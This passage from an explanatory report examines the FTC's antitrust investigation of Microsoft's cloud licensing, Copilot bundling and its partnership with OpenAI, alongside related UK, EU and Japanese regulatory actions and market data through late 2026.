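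The White House's control over the FTC matters for an investigation that began under one president, continued under another and may still be open when a third takes office. Ferguson told MLex that the president "sets the policy agenda" and that he enforces the law within it. The White House could use this control to end the Microsoft case or push it forward, though nothing public suggests that it has done either. If the FTC closes the case without explanation, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evidence was weak or the president wanted it closed.

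### How far the FTC is likely to go

Ferguson told MLex, "I want cases, I want to break case records." He also said that if he had enough evidence, he would go to court without waiting for a company to answer a civil investigative demand. Microsoft's spokesperson told Feiner that the company was "cooperating fully".

A lack of money and staff may limit Ferguson more than reluctance does. About a fifth of the FTC's workforce had left by the end of 2025, though Ferguson said this had not slowed the agency's work and that it had plenty of strong applicants. The agency is also preparing for a 2027 antitrust trial against Amazon, and Ferguson said he had spent more on that case than on any other since he became chair. A monopolization case against Microsoft would need the same kinds of expensive economists and technical experts.

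The FTC's last lawsuit against Microsoft, filed in December 2022, failed to stop the company's $69 billion purchase of the video game publisher Activision Blizzard. A judge refused to block the deal in July 2023, Microsoft completed it that October, and an appeals court upheld the judge's decision in May 2025. The FTC dropped its challenge later that month. That outcome is a poor guide to the cloud investigation, because in a merger case the agency has to predict what a company will do after a purchase. Microsoft's licensing terms have been in force since 2019, so the FTC can look for their effects.

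The FTC's defeat by Meta is more relevant because that was a monopolization case. The agency sued in 2020, arguing that Meta had illegally protected a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show Meta still had monopoly power and had failed to do so. By then Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out of its definition of the market. The agency has appealed.

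If higher courts agree with Boasberg, the FTC would take a large risk by building a case against Microsoft around AI. Nearly five years passed between the complaint against Meta and the ruling, and the market for AI assistants could change considerably over a similar period. The agency would have a stronger case on Windows Server or Office, where Microsoft's position has lasted much longer. Microsoft is already arguing that the cloud market is competitive. Its spokesperson told Feiner that Google's cloud business was growing by 63% a year.

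Courts have been more receptive to the Justice Department's cases against Google. One judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and another ruled in 2025 that it had monopolized parts of online advertising, partly by tying one advertising product to another. Those cases concerned contracts and conditions that Google imposed on customers and partners. The complaints about Microsoft's licensing and bundling are more like those cases than like the challenge to Meta's old acquisitions.

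In September 2026, Meador set out an ambitious plan for the FTC to use its own power over unfair methods of competition under Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. The agency has seldom relied on Section 5 to challenge conduct that the Sherman Act allows. Section 5 might help with the complaint that Microsoft uses strength in one market to win business in another, which the Sherman Act does not ban in itself. But appeals courts rejected three attempts to use Section 5 this way between 1980 and 1984. Ferguson was also cautious about a broad reading of Section 5 when he commented on the filing in Musk's lawsuit.

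### Ferguson's remarks on AI deals and agreements

Ferguson has shown more interest in how large companies acquire AI expertise. In January 2026 he said the FTC was starting to look at deals in which a technology company hires a startup's employees instead of buying the startup. He wanted to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection took roughly this form, and the FTC began examining it under Khan. Ferguson's remarks suggest he shares her concern about such deals, though a case against one would require different evidence from a case about software licences.

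In September, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that were asking Washington for both stricter safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies wanted the exemptions so that they could agree to limit AI development. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, even if they do it for safety.

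His doubts are consistent with his view in January 2025 that AI might challenge the big technology companies if they did not gain control of it, since an agreement among the leading developers could protect them from newer competitors. But the remarks are weak evidence about the Microsoft case, which concerns one company's conduct toward its rivals. A chair can oppose agreements between AI companies without wanting to sue any of them for monopolization.

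### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, the FTC had not announced a complaint against Microsoft, a settlement or the end of the investigation. In October, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a survey in which technology leaders across the US said they were choosing Azure mainly to avoid fees, and called on regulators to step in. To prove this, the FTC would need more than survey answers, ideally testimony from customers about specific decisions. But Feiner noted that many who complain about Microsoft do so anonymously because they fear retaliation.

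Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), published in July, reveals little about the investigation. It warns investors that US and foreign antitrust authorities "continue to scrutinize our business". Its note on legal contingencies names only one case, an Irish dispute about data protection at LinkedIn. The FTC investigation may still be open even though the note omits it, because US accounting rules generally do not require a company to disclose a claim that nobody has yet made unless the claim is probable. The FTC also cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair methods of competition, so even a lawsuit might not produce a loss that Microsoft could estimate.

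The FTC is separately investigating AI companies over possible consumer protection violations. In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That investigation rests on a different part of Section 5, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC could win such a case without showing harm to competition. OpenAI is relevant to the antitrust investigation as Microsoft's partner and possible competitor.

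## Changes in the AI market and findings by other regulators, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated their partnership three times since the FTC drafted its demand in late 2024. OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud, and Microsoft is free to compete with OpenAI. Regulators in the UK, the European Union and Japan have been examining some of the same conduct as the FTC. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest, publishing findings on Microsoft's licensing.

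### How the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement changed

Until January 2025, Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That month Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, Hyde reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI continue partnership to “drive the next phase of AI”*. OpenAI could then rent new computing power elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft kept its right to use OpenAI's models in its own products through 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their software, remained exclusive to Azure.

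A larger revision followed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032. OpenAI's API would stay exclusive to Azure until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

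In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which was investing $50 billion in OpenAI. The partnership complicated the API exclusivity. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" API requests, which a model answers without keeping track of earlier ones. Even stateless requests that came through Amazon would have to run on Azure.

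Two months later, in April, Microsoft announced an amendment that gave this up too. OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud, though they appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud.

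### Which of the FTC's AI concerns remain

The new terms most weaken the concern, raised in the FTC staff's January 2025 report, that OpenAI was locked into Azure. OpenAI still has a very large commitment to buy Azure services, but it can sell directly to Amazon's and Google's customers. Microsoft may profit from those sales too, because according to the February statement, its revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If that is still true, Microsoft has less reason to obstruct the sales, but OpenAI also has to recover the cost of Microsoft's share on each one until it reaches the cap.

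The FTC's suspicion that Microsoft stopped developing its own AI because of OpenAI is harder to assess. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, for tasks including coding, image editing and speech. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, saw the revised agreement as freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. But Microsoft still relies on OpenAI. In August, an executive told employees to use OpenAI's model by default, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

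The October 2025 agreement may even give the FTC evidence about the earlier period. If Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently, the previous contract had presumably restricted it from doing so. Such a restriction would be much stronger evidence than the timing of the cuts for linking Microsoft's abandoned projects to the OpenAI deal. But it may not have covered those projects, and Microsoft continued to develop smaller models.

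The amendments make the companies' relationship easier to examine because the size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is now public. They do not resolve whether Microsoft should have notified regulators of its original investments. The agreement with OpenAI also has little bearing on the complaints about software licensing and bundling.

### The CMA's 2025 decision on cloud services

In July 2025 an independent panel at the CMA published its final decision on the UK cloud market, after an investigation of almost two years. The panel examined the companies' internal documents and financial data, and evidence from customers and competitors. It had to decide whether anything about the market harmed competition, and could do so without finding that a company had broken the law.

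AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google had much less. Few customers switched providers. The panel blamed this partly on egress fees and on technical differences between clouds, which affect AWS's customers as well as Microsoft's. It also found that both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, a sign that competition was not pushing prices down.

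The findings on licensing concerned Microsoft alone. To test for foreclosure, the panel considered whether Microsoft could weaken Amazon and Google through its software terms, whether it would gain from doing so, and whether competition suffered. Many businesses depend on products such as Windows Server and SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, so Amazon and Google have to offer them and pay Microsoft's price. Microsoft may lose some licence revenue if high prices put customers off, but it gains if they move to Azure. The panel concluded that the terms made Amazon and Google less able to compete for customers who use this software.

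The CMA's findings are the best public support for the FTC's theory about licensing. They would not be enough for a US monopolization case, because the CMA did not have to show that Microsoft was protecting its older monopolies or was close to gaining a new one in cloud computing. The UK market also looks more favourable to such a claim than the world market, since Microsoft is roughly level with AWS in the UK.

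Microsoft rejected the decision and described the cloud market as dynamic and competitive. Its latest annual report attributes a 1% rise in server software revenue mainly to customers buying more licences for use across several clouds, so the terms evidently do not stop customers from running Microsoft software outside Azure. But Microsoft still collects a fee when customers do this, and the report does not show how much of that money comes from customers paying twice.

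The panel recommended that the CMA consider giving both Microsoft and AWS strategic market status, a designation that allows the CMA to impose conduct rules on a large digital firm. It did not order Microsoft to change its terms.

### The UK proposal on business software

In May 2026 the CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software, which has about 20 million monthly users in the UK. On October 16 it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status, according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* (2026). The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office software, security software and databases. Woollacott reported in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (2026) that the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to how hard it is for customers to switch, which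 it said was due partly to commercial practices and to how well Microsoft's products work together.

The CMA has not yet decided what to do about several practices that also interest the FTC. It is still assessing whether customers can freely choose AI tools, whether other developers can compete with Copilot on equal terms, whether Microsoft's security bundles limit choice, and how its licensing affects customers' choice of cloud. The proposal is therefore stronger evidence of Microsoft's power in older software than of harm to competition in AI.

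A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters that the company did not share the CMA's views and that its products, including Copilot, were "open and interoperable". Interoperability would let customers combine Copilot with competing services, but it does not resolve the complaint about price, because a competitor's product can work perfectly with Office and still lose sales to one included in the Office subscription.

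The CMA must make its final decision by February 2027, and any conduct rules would come later. The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025 and imposed new rules on its search business in June 2026. On the same timetable, rules for Microsoft would come around October 2027.

### The European and Japanese investigations

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Azure and AWS were important enough to qualify as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the act's numerical thresholds. The act sets rules for gatekeepers, which are platforms that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. The Commission also opened an inquiry into whether those rules suit cloud computing, where common complaints concern interoperability and bundling.

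The Commission had hoped to finish the reviews of Azure and AWS in about a year. Hale (2026) reported on December 4, in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, that the two companies could become gatekeepers. Gatekeeper status, like the UK designation, would let the regulator act without first proving that Microsoft's past conduct was illegal. Because it would also apply to Amazon, it would address problems common to large clouds as well as Microsoft's software terms.

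Japan's Fair Trade Commission inspected Microsoft's Japanese offices in February 2026. It suspected that Microsoft's licensing discouraged customers from running Microsoft software on other clouds. Google had made the same complaint in the United States and Europe.

### Control of computing capacity

A cloud company with enough of the world's computing power could decide which AI developers can grow. Microsoft has been adding capacity quickly. Its capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). That was more than double the $19 billion it spent in the quarter that ended in June 2024. Microsoft told investors that it added 88 data centers in the year to June 2026.

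Microsoft disclosed Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time in October, reporting $33.2 billion. *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the quarter, also lists $677 billion that Microsoft has yet to book as revenue from business customers' existing contracts, which cover other products as well as Azure.

Amazon's capital spending for 2026 was expected to be about $220 billion, compared with $175 billion for Microsoft, according to 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AWS's growth was accelerating in July, and Google's cloud was growing faster than Azure, according to the figure a Microsoft spokesperson gave in June. Synergy Research Group put Microsoft's share of the world cloud market at 20% in the third quarter of 2025, behind AWS at 29% and ahead of Google at 13%. Two years earlier, Microsoft's share was a few points higher and Google's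 a few points lower. But Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that Azure had again gained share, so the trend depends on what Microsoft and Synergy each count.

Microsoft has also struggled to meet demand. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that in October 2025 Microsoft executives expected to be short of cloud capacity until at least mid-2026. A shortage gives Microsoft some power over customers who cannot find capacity elsewhere, but it also sends business to competitors, as when OpenAI turned to other clouds.

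The largest developers now buy from several providers. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, and in April 2026 it committed to spend at least $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. A startup cannot sign contracts of that size and may have to wait for computing capacity behind companies that can. This is a reason to worry about concentration among a few cloud companies and developers, but that problem would be hard to fix by suing Microsoft alone.

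### Copilot in Office and Windows

Microsoft can also offer its AI to businesses that already use Office and Windows. In July 2026, it reported more than 30 million paid seats, or individual subscriptions, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, twice as many as in January (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft 365 itself had more than 450 million paid business seats at the start of the year. On those figures, about one Microsoft 365 user in 15 had the paid version of Copilot.

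That is a modest result for a company with so many existing customers. Many of them evidently see little reason to pay extra, or prefer another assistant. In October 2025 Microsoft counted 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, including the consumer versions. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, even though OpenAI had no office suite or operating system to distribute it through.

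But use of Copilot is growing fast. Daily users rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), a report on Microsoft's call with investors. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose more than eightfold. Microsoft gave no new total for paid seats.

Microsoft's newest bundle, E7, is closer to what the FTC asked competitors about. It adds Copilot, the Entra product family (which includes Entra ID) and a system for managing AI agents to the office and security products in Microsoft's cheaper E5 subscription. E7 already has millions of paid seats. A customer who buys it mainly for Copilot also gets identity and security software, and so has less reason to pay another company for either. Customers can still buy the cheaper subscription, so the FTC might have to challenge the bundle's price instead of calling the bundle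 a tie.

Microsoft also influences which AI models people use inside Copilot. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries go through an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task. Nadella argued that this makes models compete for every request and prevents customers from becoming dependent on one developer. It could do that if Microsoft chose models purely on quality and cost, but Microsoft now has its own models to promote, and a developer that lost requests might not know why. To tell whether the system favours Microsoft's models, the FTC would need data on how it chooses.

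### Financial ties to leading developers

Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, a leading AI developer that is also one of its largest customers. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest. In the year ending that month, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. Bloomberg estimated this at about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

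Microsoft does not report its AI revenue for the full year, so Bloomberg estimated it at about $34 billion by assuming that the 123% growth rate Microsoft reported for March had continued, as Where's Your Ed At explained. If growth was slower or faster, OpenAI's share would be different, but only a large error would bring it below half.

OpenAI has continued to become more important to Microsoft. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter, about 11% of the total. On the October call with investors, Nadella said that relying on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity" is "not a business". Microsoft has many more customers than that, but its AI revenue depends heavily on OpenAI.

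The FTC staff report suggested that Microsoft was the less dependent partner. That is now less clear, because OpenAI can take new business elsewhere and Microsoft would find the revenue it gets from OpenAI hard to replace. Microsoft still has considerable influence through its stake, its licence and OpenAI's commitment to Azure, so it would be difficult to argue that either company simply controls the other.

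Microsoft and Amazon now both own part of OpenAI and one of its main competitors, Anthropic. Both developers also compete with Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI products. Microsoft, which has also invested in the French developer Mistral, recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026. Amazon, a longtime investor in Anthropic, had built a stake of roughly 5% in OpenAI by July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

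These investments have helped OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, which can fund its own models from its other businesses. Both companies need vast sums to keep up, and few investors other than large technology companies can supply that much. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has argued that no single model will dominate, and Nadella has made a similar prediction. Both have an interest in that outcome, since their companies sell access to many models. However, an investor that profits from both OpenAI and Anthropic may gain less from a price war between them. To build a case on this concern, the FTC would need evidence that the shared investors had influenced either company's decisions or passed information between them.
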